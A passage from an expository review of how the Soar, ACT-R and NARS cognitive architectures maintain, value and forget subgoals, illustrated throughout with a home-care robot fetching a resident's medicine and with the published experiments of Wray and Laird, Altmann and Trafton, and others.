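The most direct remedy is for programmers to write rules that remove outdated assumptions. One such rule would delete the robot's plan to visit the cabinet whenever the robot is holding the medicine. But this takes many rules. TacAir-Soar, for example, has over 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep, and an assumption in one subtask may depend on facts at any level above it. Wray and Laird found that programmers spent much effort on such rules and still missed cases, so the agents failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce. Wray and Laird therefore looked for an architectural solution, which would work for every task.

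Their first attempt was *Assumption Justification*. For each assumption in a substate, Soar recorded the facts in higher states on which it depended and removed only that assumption when one of them changed. This is the most precise method because it leaves unrelated work untouched, but it needs a lot of bookkeeping. An assumption that replaces an earlier one may later lose its support, so Soar had to keep the earlier one in case it needed restoring. It also had to track assumptions that had gained a second set of reasons. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of assertions in a substate. When members of the Soar group tried the method in a flight simulator called Air-Soar, the agent took at least twice as long as before. The stored records also kept growing during manoeuvres that lasted several minutes, and Wray and Laird abandoned the approach.

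Soar already had a mechanism that needed less computation, called *Fixed Hierarchical Justification*. When Soar created a substate, it recorded a fixed list of the facts that had led to it, and it deleted the whole substate if one of them changed. If the robot created a substate because it was evening and the resident had not taken the medicine, the list would contain only those two facts. The robot would check the medicine's location later, while making its plan, so the location would not be on the list and Soar would keep the plan even if the medicine was moved.

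The solution they adopted, *Dynamic Hierarchical Justification*, extends the list each time Soar stores an assumption in a substate, adding the higher-level facts that the assumption depended on. If any fact on the list changes, Soar deletes the entire substate and all the substates below it. It never has to restore an old assumption or decide which ones to keep, and in the worst case the work grows only in proportion to the number of assertions. Soar avoids the extra work by treating everything in a substate as if it depended on the same facts. Wray and Laird argue that this is roughly true if the programmer has divided the task well.

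### The goal dependency set

In Soar, the list is called the goal dependency set. The current manual describes the same mechanism, with one list for each substate. Only persistent assertions add facts to the list, because temporary inferences already disappear when their reasons change. If a persistent assertion rests on a temporary inference, Soar traces the reasoning back to facts in higher states and adds those. Results don't add to the list because they belong to a higher state.

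When the visitor hands the medicine to the robot, the mechanism works as follows.

1. The top state contains three facts: it is evening, the resident has not taken the medicine, and the medicine is in the cabinet. The first two lead Soar to select "give the medicine". No rule can carry out this operator directly, so Soar creates a substate.
2. In the substate, the robot makes a plan to go to the cabinet, open it and carry the medicine to the resident. The plan is persistent and depends on the medicine's location, so Soar adds "the medicine is in the cabinet" to the goal dependency set.
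3. The robot starts to carry out the plan. "Go to the cabinet" leads to another substate, in which the robot chooses a route.
4. The visitor puts the medicine in the robot's gripper. A rule in the top state changes the medicine's location from "in the cabinet" to "in the gripper".
5. The old location was in the goal dependency set, so Soar deletes the first substate, its plan and the substate for choosing a route.
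6. "Give the medicine" remains selected, because it is still evening and the resident still has not taken the medicine. Soar creates a new substate, where the robot makes a shorter plan: carry the medicine to the resident.

Soar has removed the subgoal of opening the cabinet but kept its parent. To do this, it only had to detect that a fact used in the plan had changed, without calculating that opening the cabinet had become worthless.

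The outcome still depends on two rules that the programmer has to write. The robot can't see into a closed cabinet, so the medicine's location is a remembered fact, and Soar doesn't update it without the rule in step 4. A command to drive to the cabinet may also have reached the top state before the visitor arrived. Motor commands persist, so another rule has to cancel or replace it.

### Wray and Laird's experiments

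Wray and Laird compared the fixed and dynamic versions in two simulated domains. Other people had already written the fixed agents and tuned them for performance. Wray and Laird converted these agents to the dynamic version, keeping the same division into subtasks and changing rules only where correct behaviour required it.

In the Dynamic Blocks World, a simulated gripper built a tower of three blocks from each of 981 starting arrangements. Nothing moved unless the agent moved it, so the dynamic mechanism could help little, and the test mainly measured its overhead. The second domain was a reduced version of TacAir-Soar, in which a lead aircraft patrolled and intercepted an enemy while a second aircraft, the wing, flew in formation with it. Each run lasted ten minutes of simulated time, and the averages cover 43 to 56 runs for each type of agent.

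| Average per task or run | Blocks, fixed | Blocks, dynamic | Lead, fixed | Lead, dynamic | Wing, fixed | Wing, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the agent | 188 | 175 | 591 | 539 | 591 | 539 |
| Decisions | 87.1 | 141.1 | 8,974 | 8,974 | 8,958 | 8,958 |
| Rule firings | 720 | 856 | 2,438 | 2,064 | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Processing time (ms) | 413 | 392 | 1,683 | 1,030 | 12,576 | 2,175 |

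The dynamic agents needed 7 per cent fewer rules in the Blocks World and 9 per cent fewer in the flight simulation. Wray and Laird think the change saved programmers more work than these figures suggest, because the rules they could leave out were often the hardest to write. Converting the flight agents was laborious and took 235 additions, deletions and changes. Some of the old rules had worked only by relying on inconsistent information.

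Soar made 62 per cent more decisions in the Blocks World because it kept discarding subtasks and creating them again. For instance, the rule for starting to stack a block assumed that the gripper was empty, so picking up the block removed the subtask. The programmers had to add 16 rules for choosing a subtask with a block already in the gripper. Without such rules, the fixed agent could not solve any problem that began with the gripper holding a block. In the flight simulation, the number of decisions does not measure repeated work, because Wray and Laird ran the simulator at a constant rate.

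The reductions in processing time are harder to attribute to the mechanism. The 5 per cent fall in the Blocks World came from rules that took less computation to match against memory, and Wray and Laird warn that other tasks might not show it. The wing's processing time fell by about 83 per cent, largely because of a change in where motor commands were stored. The fixed version sometimes sent the same command twice because one subtask could not detect what another had sent. The dynamic version stored commands in the top state, where every subtask could check them, but a programmer could have made that change without the new mechanism. The storage change had less effect on the lead's 39 per cent reduction, although the lead's rules had changed too.

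The results suggest that the dynamic version needed somewhat less hand-written knowledge and did not slow these agents down overall. Wray and Laird did not compare it with Assumption Justification, which they had already dropped. A small additional test gives more direct evidence about reliability. When someone moved a block in the middle of a task, the fixed agent failed because its programmer had assumed blocks would stay put. The dynamic agent had no rules written for this event, but it dropped the outdated subtask and chose a suitable one.

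### The cost of discarding a subgoal

When Soar deletes a substate, it loses work that is still valid along with the part that is outdated. If one enemy plane flees, the TacAir-Soar agent has to restart its count. A home-care robot whose plan depended on the resident's exact position would have to make a new plan each time the resident took a step. Its programmer could avoid this by making the plan depend on which room the resident is in.

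Repeated interruptions also delay action. In the flight simulation, the fixed agent fired its missile an average of 0.27 seconds after an enemy came within range. The dynamic agent, which kept revising its aim as the aircraft moved, took an average of 0.95 seconds. Wray and Laird say that its aim was more accurate and that no additional enemies escaped, but such a delay could matter in a task with a tighter deadline. They accept that constant regeneration could be crippling in a domain that does not divide into largely separate subtasks.

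Some sequences need protection from interruption. A programmer can have the agent copy the relevant facts into the top state before it begins, so that the subtask depends on the copies and not on the changing situation. This deliberately commits the agent to the subtask, and the programmer must also write rules that end the commitment. Until those rules fire, the agent may be acting on outdated facts.

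Interrupting a task may leave a hazard behind. Wray and Laird give the example of a cook who must take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. The robot faces a similar problem if a smoke alarm sounds while the cabinet is open. Soar deletes the medicine substate when the robot switches to taking the resident outside, but the cabinet door stays open. The robot will close it later only if the top state contains a record of the unfinished task and a rule for dealing with it.

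By 2003, Soar's released version had included the dynamic mechanism for more than three years. The current manual still recommends it. The manual acknowledges that deleting a whole state may seem a "severe over-reaction", but says that finding the specific outdated assumption would take more computation. It advises programmers to write operators that can safely restart, and to put anything the agent must remember in the top state. For agents in changing environments, it says, this will often be most of their persistent information.

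That advice limits the protection, because the top state has no state above it and so no dependencies for Soar to track. A remembered fact or top-level goal stored there as a persistent entry stays until a rule removes it, even if it is outdated.

Wray and Laird also point out that the mechanism detects only changes in facts that the agent's reasoning has used. If the resident shows signs of an allergic reaction, but no rule involved in giving the medicine tests for them, the goal dependency set does not change and the robot continues. To recognise that the medicine no longer serves the resident's health, the robot would need more rules or a prediction of the kind Yudkowsky proposed.

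## How ACT-R values subgoals and remembers them

In Soar, a substate receives a problem to solve but no share of the parent goal's value. The 1998 version of ACT-R, which John Anderson and Christian Lebiere described in a book that year, calculated each subgoal's value from its parent's. It kept all the goals on a goal stack, with the newest subgoal first. ACT-R researchers later replaced the value calculation with learning from reward and stopped treating the stack as an account of how people remember goals.

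ACT-R's developers judge a mechanism by how well it matches human behaviour, so one that forgets goals may be a good model of the mind even if it would be undesirable in a robot.

### Choosing a rule by expected gain

ACT-R has one memory for facts and another for if-then rules. Unlike Soar, it fires only one rule at a time, so it has to choose which one to fire. Some rules act directly, and others create subgoals. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) gives the example of a rule for adding two numbers that "pushes" a subgoal, or puts it on top of ACT-R's stack of goals. When ACT-R achieves a subgoal, it "pops" it off the stack and returns to the goal underneath.

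In the 1998 version, the choice between rules depended on their expected gain. Rudin and Duek (2015), in *Subsymbolic Performance of ACT-R*, a class handout that reproduces pages of the book, give the formula:

E = PG − C

- G is the value of the current goal in seconds, meaning the most time that the goal is worth.
- P is the probability of achieving the goal if the rule fires. It equals q × r, where q is the probability that the rule and any subgoals it sets succeed, and r is the probability of achieving the goal after that.
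- C is the expected cost in seconds. It equals a + b, where a is the time taken by the rule and its subgoals, and b is the time from then until the goal is achieved.

ACT-R adds random noise to each expected gain and tries the rule with the highest total. If no matching rule has a positive expected gain, it pops the goal as a failure and returns to the parent goal.

### Setting a subgoal's value from its parent's

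The same quantities give the value of a subgoal, G′:

G′ = rG − b

After achieving the subgoal, the system has a probability r of achieving the parent goal and needs b more seconds of work. In the book's example, someone solving an equation has a goal worth 18 and considers the subgoal of turning 3(x − 2) into 3x − 6. If this succeeds, the chance of achieving the parent goal is 2/3 and the remaining work takes 3 seconds. The subgoal is therefore worth 2/3 × 18 − 3 = 9.

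The formula assumes that a goal ends, so the robot's top-level goal needs an end point. Suppose the robot achieves "keep the resident well" for the evening when it finds the resident well at bedtime, and its developers value this at 1,000 seconds.

| Goal | Chance that it leads to its parent (r) | Time still needed for the parent (b) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the resident well | – | – | 1,000 |
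| The resident takes the evening medicine | 0.8 | 50 s | 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750 |
| The medicine cabinet is open | 0.9 | 75 s | 0.9 × 750 − 75 = 600 |

Values fall at each level, so deeper subgoals justify less effort. Suppose the cabinet is jammed, and the only matching rule is a repair that takes 700 seconds and works 90 per cent of the time. For a goal worth 1,000, the rule's expected gain would be 0.9 × 1,000 − 700 = 200. The cabinet subgoal is worth only 600, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 600 − 700 = −160. The robot therefore gives up on the cabinet and returns to the medicine goal, where another rule might lead it to telephone the pharmacist. Anderson and Lebiere thought this matched human behaviour, since a mathematician will put less effort into a minor step than into the theorem it is meant to help prove.

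The parent's value also affects which method the robot chooses. Pulling harder on the door might take 5 seconds and work 70 per cent of the time, while fetching a tool takes 105 seconds and works 90 per cent of the time. With the cabinet worth 600, the expected gains are 415 for pulling and 435 for the tool, so the robot usually fetches the tool. If the developers had valued the top-level goal at 700, the cabinet would be worth 384, and pulling would have the higher expected gain, 264 against 241 for the tool.

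Errors pass down in the same way. If the medicine keeps the resident well on only 50 per cent of evenings, rather than 80 per cent, the medicine goal should be worth 450 seconds and the cabinet goal 330. A robot that still uses 0.8 overvalues the cabinet goal by 270 seconds, and opening the door successfully does not correct the mistake. An overestimate of the top-level value becomes smaller in seconds but larger in proportion as it passes down. Setting that value 10 per cent too high, at 1,100, raises the cabinet goal's value from 600 to 672, which is 12 per cent too high. The formula also assumes that r stays the same however the robot achieves the subgoal, so it would overvalue crushing a slow-release tablet, just as multiplying down Yudkowsky's chain does.

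All these values depend on the top-level G, which the theory does not derive from anything else. Researchers chose whatever value best fitted their data. In an experiment that Myers and colleagues published in 1963, people repeatedly chose between two options. When one option was right 70 per cent of the time, unpaid participants chose it on 75 per cent of trials, and those with ten cents at stake on each choice chose it on 87 per cent. Anderson and Lebiere reproduced the pattern across several such conditions by setting G to 2.86 for the unpaid group and 4.66 for the paid one. Money plausibly makes a goal more valuable, but as Rudin and Duek point out, the model's choices then depend on a number that the researchers obtained only by fitting it to the data.

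### Learning a rule's value from reward

The 1998 version learned P and C from experience. P was the share of a rule's past uses that ended in success, and C was the average time those uses took. Fu and Anderson's *Extending the Computational Abilities of the Procedural Learning Mechanism in ACT-R* (2004) gives an example in which the goal is worth 20 and a rule starts with one success, one failure and 0.5 seconds of total effort. The rule's expected gain is 0.5 × 20 − 0.25 = 9.75. After another success that takes 0.1 seconds, P rises to 0.67, C falls to 0.2, and the expected gain rises to 13.13.

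This method records only whether a rule succeeded. Fu and Anderson give the example of a physician choosing among three treatments, who needs to learn how well each one works, not just whether it works. They also thought it awkward to explain the effect of payment by changing G, because G is not supposed to be under a person's strategic control. Another reason for a change was research showing that dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it receives. They proposed that ACT-R learn from the same difference. Their version matched the payment data about as well as the old one, with two adjustable parameters instead of three.

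ACT-R later adopted a simpler rule of this type. The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* give it as follows:

U ← U + α(R − t − U)

U is a rule's utility, which now determines how likely ACT-R is to choose the rule. R is the reward, t is the number of seconds between when the rule fires and when the reward arrives, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 by default according to *Utility Learning* (2020). When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates all the rules that fired recently.

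Suppose the robot receives a reward of 100 when it sees the resident swallow the tablet. The rule "pull the handle" fired 60 seconds earlier and has a utility of 10, so its new utility is 10 + 0.2 × (100 − 60 − 10) = 16. "Hand over the tablet" also has a utility of 10 but fired only 5 seconds earlier, so it rises to 27. Tamborello and Byrne explain that a rule's utility converges on the average reward it receives. If every evening went the same way, the two rules' utilities would settle at 40 and 95.

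These numbers reflect past rewards, not the present value of the parent goal. Suppose a doctor stops the medicine once the utilities have settled. In the 1998 version, a programmer could set the value of the medicine goal to 0. Every rule for that goal would then have a negative expected gain, and the robot would abandon the goal at once. Under the current equation, "pull the handle" still has a utility of 40. If the robot keeps using the rule each evening and receives a reward of 0 a minute later, the rule's utility falls to 20, then 4, and drops below zero only after the third evening. If no reward arrives, not even a reward of 0, the utility does not change.

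The goal still affects behaviour because rules can test for it. If a programmer removes the medicine goal from the robot's memory, every rule that requires that goal stops matching. The goal therefore helps determine which rules compete, but no longer determines their values.

Because ACT-R subtracts time from reward, early rules in a long task can end up with negative utility even if the task cannot succeed without them. For example, a rule that fires 150 seconds before a reward of 100 settles at a utility of −50. The programmer can increase the final reward or add a reward for an intermediate step, such as 30 for opening the cabinet. As with rewards in a Soar substate, the architecture does not link that 30 to the value of the resident's health.

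### Putting motivation back into the goal

Yang and Stocco, in *A Model of Motivation and Effort Allocation in the ACT-R Cognitive Architecture*, object to this separation of goals from value. They point out that in current ACT-R, the module that holds the goal has no connection to reward, which conflicts with findings in neuroscience. They propose storing a number M with the goal to represent motivation. When the model achieves the goal, it receives M as its reward, which the usual equation passes back to the rules that led there. M also keeps its older meaning, the longest time worth spending on the goal.

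Yang and Stocco first tested the idea with ten competing rules, ordered from those that took little effort and seldom earned a reward to those that took a lot of effort and usually did. The model most often chose the seventh rule at medium difficulty, the ninth when the task was harder, and the sixth when it was easier. A larger M also led it to choose a rule that took more effort. These results agree with an existing theory of mental effort, but Yang and Stocco had set the effort and reward values to follow that theory's curves. The results therefore show that ACT-R can express the theory, but not that people behave this way.

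Their second model performed the Simon task, in which a person presses a left or right button according to a shape and ignores which side of the screen it appears on. M determined how long the model would keep rechecking an answer it judged wrong. Like people, the model was slower and less accurate when the shape appeared on the side opposite the correct button. However, the model extended an earlier model of the same task, so this result is weak evidence for M.

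For the home-care robot, M would again link a goal to the value of the rules that serve it, but only through learning. If the developers doubled M for the medicine goal, the utilities of those rules would begin to rise only after the robot next achieved the goal. The 1998 formula would have changed their values immediately.

### Doubts about the goal stack

With a stack, the robot cannot forget which goal comes next. However long it takes to open the cabinet, it then pops that goal and returns to "the resident takes the evening medicine". Anderson and Lebiere doubted such perfect memory even in 1998. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, quote them as "not being particularly sanguine about this feature" and suggesting that the Tower of Hanoi might expose problems with it.

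The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move disk 4 to peg C, a player first has to move disk 3 to peg B, which requires disk 2 on peg C, which requires disk 1 on peg B. The player sets these subgoals before the first move and needs most of them again later. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere took the timing of people's moves as support for ACT-R's goal structures. But ACT-R kept its goals on a stack, which returns every stored goal instantly and without error, while people take time to recall their goals and sometimes make mistakes.

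In 2001, Anderson and Douglass trained people to solve 15-move problems with an explicit subgoaling strategy. Anderson et al. report in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* that accuracy and speed were both strongly related to the number of subgoals a person had to create. Hodgetts and Jones add in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* that people slowed down when they had to retrieve an earlier goal, and slowed down more if they had set it longer ago. They were also more likely to forget goals that they had suspended for longer. Storing a goal explained very little of the variation in timing, so Anderson and Douglass concluded that people do not put considerable effort into preparing a goal before setting it aside.

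One ACT-R model stored goals as ordinary facts that fade with disuse. Each subgoal included a pointer to its parent goal, so the model could fail to retrieve the parent but could not retrieve the wrong goal.

### Activation, decay and cues

In ACT-R, every stored fact has an activation, a number that determines how likely the system is to retrieve it and how quickly. Altmann and Trafton apply this to goals. With their simplified term for past use, the activation A of a goal is:

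A = ln(n / √T) + Σ WS

Here n is the number of times the system has retrieved the goal, and T is the number of seconds since it formed the goal. The sum covers the cues the system is attending to, where W is the attention given to a cue and S is the strength of the link between that cue and the goal. Each retrieval raises n, which strengthens the goal. Once the system turns to other work, n stops growing while T keeps rising, so the goal decays.

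Two equations from Anderson et al. convert activation into performance:

Chance of retrieval = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

Time to retrieve = F × e^(−A)

The threshold τ is the activation at which retrieval succeeds half the time, s is the amount of noise (typically about 0.4), and F scales the time. Suppose the robot retrieves the medicine goal 20 times in the first two seconds, then sets it aside while it deals with the cabinet. With a threshold of 0, F is about 0.35 seconds. Without any cues, the equations give:

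| Time since the robot formed the goal | Activation | Chance of retrieval | Time to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.65 | over 99% | 0.02 s |
| 32 seconds | 1.26 | 96% | 0.10 s |
| 400 seconds | 0 | 50% | 0.35 s |
| 1,600 seconds | −0.69 | 15% | 0.70 s |

After about 27 minutes at the cabinet, the robot would usually fail to recall why it wanted the cabinet open.

Altmann and Trafton also include interference, in which other goals compete for retrieval. The most active goal directs behaviour, even if it is the wrong one. If the robot formed the cabinet goal 100 seconds ago and strengthened it as much as the medicine goal, its activation is ln(20/10) = 0.69. The medicine goal, now 400 seconds old, has an activation of 0. When the door opens, memory is therefore more likely to return the finished subgoal than the unfinished parent goal.

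A cue can reverse this. If the tablet box is linked only to the medicine goal, looking at the box might add about 2 to that goal's activation, which takes it well past 0.69. If the box is linked to three facts, each link is weaker, so the boost is only 2 − ln 3 = 0.90, and random noise could easily let the cabinet goal win. ACT-R forms a link only if it attends to the cue while retrieving the goal, so the robot has to notice the box before it suspends the medicine goal and again afterwards.

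Strengthening a goal more would keep it available for longer, but the goal would also keep interfering after the system had achieved it. A robot with this kind of memory might retrieve "the resident takes the evening medicine" an hour after the resident had taken it and, unless another rule checked for this, offer a second dose. Altmann and Trafton therefore regard decay as useful. It clears away old goals and makes the system periodically reconsider what it is doing.

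### Testing the activation model

Altmann and Trafton built their model in ACT-R with the goal stack turned off, and compared it with data that Anderson and his co-workers had published in 1993 on people solving four-disk and five-disk problems. The participants had received a hint to place the larger disks first, and the starting positions varied so they could not memorise the moves. On four-disk problems, the first move took 9.7 seconds on average, while even-numbered moves took only about 2 seconds each. In the model, the long pause is the time needed to form and strengthen four goals in turn.

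The model accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in move times on four-disk problems and 95 per cent on five-disk problems. When Altmann and Trafton disabled its ability to retrieve old goals, forcing it to plan again from the start, the five-disk figure fell to 52 per cent. The model's fit on five-disk problems therefore depended on its memory for goals. But an earlier model that used the stack fitted the move times equally well, so move times alone were not enough to choose between the two.

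To test the model on errors, Altmann and Trafton kept all its settings fixed after fitting the move times, then ran 2,000 simulated trials to predict how many moves people would need.

| Average number of moves | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 15 | 31 |
| Stack model | 15 | 31 |
| Activation model | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| Participants | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The activation model's errors came within 10 per cent of the participants' on both problems, including the sharp increase with a fifth disk. Nobody had adjusted the model to match those errors, so this match is better evidence than the fit to move times. Still, both measures came from the same experiment, and the stack model was bound to fail the comparison because it had no theory of errors. The test also could not show that people rely on cues, because nobody had varied them.

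Later experiments interrupted people as they solved the Tower of London, a similar puzzle, here with five disks of equal size. *Interruption of the tower of London task* reports that people took longer to resume a goal after an interruption, and longer still if they had suspended the goal for more time or if the interrupting task was more complex. *Interrupting Problem Solving* notes that any such delay contradicts the goal stack.

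Hodgetts and Jones then tested the two memory models against each other. In their first experiment, 24 students solved puzzles on a computer, and a short mood questionnaire interrupted some six-move problems after the third move. The questionnaire covered the puzzle immediately in one session, while the puzzle stayed visible in the other. Anderson and Douglass's model predicts no difference, because in that model people do not prepare before switching tasks. The activation model predicts that people resume faster when they have a chance to link the goal to something on the screen. Across the experiments, people resumed faster when they had a chance to prepare and more slowly when the visual cues changed during the interruption.

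Hodgetts and Jones cite studies in which encouraging people to rehearse their goals or make notes before an interruption made performance worse. In another study, visible cues helped when people waited eight seconds before the interrupting task, but not when they waited two, four or six. The evidence against a perfect goal stack is strong, but it is less certain how much people gain from cues and whether they form the links automatically.

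### Losing the parent goal while the subgoal runs

With this kind of memory, the robot can keep acting on a subgoal after forgetting the parent goal. When a visitor hands it the medicine, the robot has to retrieve the goal "the resident takes the evening medicine" to recognise that it no longer needs the cabinet. Holding the tablet box may prime that goal. If it doesn't, the cabinet goal stays the most active and the robot keeps pulling at the door.

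The smoke alarm creates a longer gap. Altmann and Trafton point out that people can use the time between hearing a fire alarm and leaving the building to link their current goal to a cue. If the robot attended to the tablet box while the alarm rang, seeing the box on its return would make it more likely to resume the medicine task. If someone had put the box away in the meantime, the resident might miss a dose.

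A related mistake is forgetting a step that comes after the main goal is complete, such as taking the original out of the photocopier or replacing the petrol cap before driving away. In Byrne and Bovair's 1997 model, the main goal primes its remaining steps only while it is active, so the last step loses that priming once the main goal is complete. Closing the medicine cabinet is such a step, because the resident has already taken the medicine by the time the robot should close it.

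An engineer does not need to copy these weaknesses and could keep every suspended goal in a permanent record with a link to its parent. This would prevent forgetting, but it would also remove the decay that clears out old goals, so the engineer would have to write rules for deciding when a stored goal is finished or no longer worth pursuing.

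## How NARS combines the demands of many goals

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which grew out of Pei Wang's 1995 doctoral thesis, is an attempt to build general intelligence as a single reasoning program. In NARS, several goals can add to or subtract from the value of the same subgoal. NARS also forgets goals, because its designers assume that no general-purpose system has the resources to keep everything. ACT-R's developers let goals fade for a different reason, which is that people forget them.

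NARS is designed on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are always insufficient. It has finite processing power, must respond in real time, and has to accept problems that nobody anticipated. "Non-axiomatic" means that it holds no belief as a permanent axiom. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes all its beliefs as revisable according to evidence. The lecture notes *Goal and Operation* conclude that its goals may therefore conflict, compete for resources and change. For example, a home-care robot's developers might give it the goal "keep the resident well", and the resident's daughter might ask for quiet after nine, without anyone having checked that the two are compatible.

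NARS has no special place for a top-level goal. According to *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021), each new copy of the system starts without goals and acquires its first ones while running. The robot's developers would enter "keep the resident well" as an original goal, in the same format as the goals the robot later derives from it.

### Desire-value

NARS attaches two numbers to every belief. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for it, w⁻ the amount against it, and w the total, then:

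frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + 1)

Suppose the robot has opened the medicine cabinet on 10 evenings, and the resident took the medicine on 9 of them. The belief "if the cabinet is open, the resident takes the medicine" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. After 90 successes in 100 evenings, the frequency is still 0.9, but the confidence is 0.99.

A goal has a similar pair of numbers, its desire-value. Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, define the desire-value of an event S as the truth-value of the statement "S leads to D", where D is the state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. Nobody spells out D or stores it in memory. It only lets the system treat questions about desires as questions about beliefs and use the same arithmetic for both. In an idealised case, the desire-value can be calculated by counting the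 event's consequences. If the robot believes that opening the cabinet has four consequences, three good for its goals and one bad, the desire-value of opening it has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8.

*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) gives the functions used in OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a working version of NARS. Three of them are most relevant to combining the demands of many goals.

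*Deduction* derives a goal from another goal and a belief. If the goal G has the values f₁ and c₁, and the belief "S leads to G" has f₂ and c₂, then S receives:

f = f₁f₂

c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

*Revision* pools separate bodies of evidence about the same event by adding them:

w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺

w⁻ = w₁⁻ + w₂⁻

*Expectation* reduces the pair to one number for making decisions:

d = c(f − ½) + ½

With no evidence, d is 0.5. It approaches 1 as favourable evidence accumulates and 0 as unfavourable evidence does.

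Other versions of NARS have used a different function for deriving goals. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, points out that Wang's book on the logic does not explicitly specify a goal-deriving function for each rule, and that some programmers calculated a derived goal's confidence as c₁c₂, which gives derived goals more weight.

### From proposal to pursuit

For the robot's evening task, the process runs as follows.

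1. The system selects the goal "the resident takes the evening medicine" and the belief that the resident takes it if the cabinet is open.
2. It applies the belief backwards and proposes "the medicine cabinet is open" as a derived goal.
3. It calculates a desire-value for this event and pools it with any evidence it already has about how desirable the event is.
4. It compares the event's expectation with a decision threshold, and pursues the event only if the expectation is higher.
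5. If the cabinet is already open, nothing remains to be done. If the event is an operation that the robot can execute, the robot executes it. Otherwise the system looks for beliefs from which to derive further goals.

Wang explains the delay between proposal and pursuit in *The self-organization of goals*, part of an online book on the theory behind NARS. A system that acted on each derived goal at once might carry out an operation for one goal and only then detect that it had ruined a more important one. Hahm, Xu and Wang treat the threshold as a constant that measures the system's caution. ONA applies the threshold only to operations, so its other subgoals compete for processing without having to pass it.

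Suppose that the medicine goal has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, that each belief linking one goal to the next has 0.9 for both, and that the threshold is 0.6. The robot is standing at the cabinet and believes so with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The functions give:

| Event | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident takes the evening medicine | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
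| The medicine cabinet is open | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The robot is at the cabinet and pulls the handle | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| The robot pulls the handle | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

The robot pulls the handle. One more link of the same strength would have lowered the expectation to 0.56, and the robot would have done nothing without other evidence in favour. Subgoals also lost value with depth in the 1998 version of ACT-R, partly because of the time they would take. The NARS functions have no term for time, and a subgoal's value falls only because each uncertain step weakens the evidence.

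A goal's importance only weakly affects its subgoals under these functions. Developers who consider the medicine vital could enter that goal with a confidence of 0.99, or 99 units of evidence instead of 9. The cabinet subgoal would then receive 4.0 units instead of 2.7, so an elevenfold increase in the goal's evidence would raise the subgoal's by a factor of only 1.5. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a parent goal with eleven times the value would give its subgoal eleven times the value.

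### When two goals disagree about the cabinet

Wang and Hammer describe what happens when one goal favours an event and another opposes it. Suppose the resident is confused tonight, and the robot also has the goal "the other medicines are out of the resident's reach", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It believes, with a frequency and confidence of 0.9 each, that they are out of reach if the cabinet is closed. Deduction gives "the cabinet is closed" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. Evidence for a closed cabinet is evidence against an open one, so the system swaps the two kinds of evidence and gives "the medicine cabinet is open" a frequency of 0.1.

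| Desire for an open cabinet | Evidence for | Evidence against | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the medicine goal | 2.42 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| From the safe-storage goal | 0.27 | 2.42 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Pooled | 2.69 | 2.69 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The pooled expectation is below the threshold, so the robot leaves the cabinet closed. The medicine goal still has an expectation of 0.95, and the robot can keep deriving other ways to achieve it, such as asking a neighbour to fetch the tablet.

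No programmer had to rank the two goals or write a rule for confused residents. Wang and Hammer see this as an advantage over methods that score every outcome with a single value function. In their view, a general-purpose system's goals change over time and cannot always be compared on one scale, so the system has to work out how desirable an event is while it runs. However, the robot weighs only the goals it has considered so far. If it acts on the medicine goal before it considers the safe-storage goal, it will open the cabinet.

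The result also depends on how the robot's knowledge is worded. Suppose the robot has no belief about closed cabinets, but represents the same danger as a belief that the other medicines are out of reach only one time in ten when the cabinet is open. Deduction now gives an open cabinet a frequency of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.08, because the low frequency also lowers the confidence. Pooling this with the evidence from the medicine goal reduces the expectation from 0.79 to 0.78, and the robot opens the cabinet. This happens because deduction treats a link that usually fails as a missing reason for acting, rather than as a reason against it.

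Xu found a related fault in how NARS researchers have written avoidance goals. They usually wrote "avoid a fall" as the goal "no fall". But on almost every evening when the robot opens the cabinet, the resident doesn't fall afterwards, so backward inference would propose opening the cabinet as a way to achieve "no fall". In Xu's own example, pressing a button is usually harmless but often hurts when a light is on. Because the general belief is stronger (0.9 against 0.7), a system whose goal is to avoid being hurt may press the button even with the light on. Yudkowsky's formula avoids this mistake by subtracting the chance of the same outcome without the action.

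Xu proposes a separate type of sentence, the anti-goal, for an event the system wants to avoid. Anything that leads to the unwanted event becomes unwanted too. The system can also turn an anti-goal directly into the positive goal of preventing the event. Before it can derive a goal of performing a particular action from this, it has to learn that the action prevents the event, which requires evidence that the event happens without the action and doesn't happen with it. In the cabinet case, the anti-goal would be "the other medicines are within reach". From the belief that an open cabinet puts them within reach, the robot would derive opposition as strong as that in the table, without needing a belief about closed cabinets.

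Xu tested the idea in a small program with one button. The program pressed at random for 80 cycles to learn what followed, then acted for another 80 on the goals it had derived. It pressed when pressing produced food or prevented harm, and did not press when pressing caused harm or prevented food. Each test involved only one goal or anti-goal, so the experiment tested the direction of the inferences but not how the system weighs one demand against another.

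### Priority, durability and forgetting

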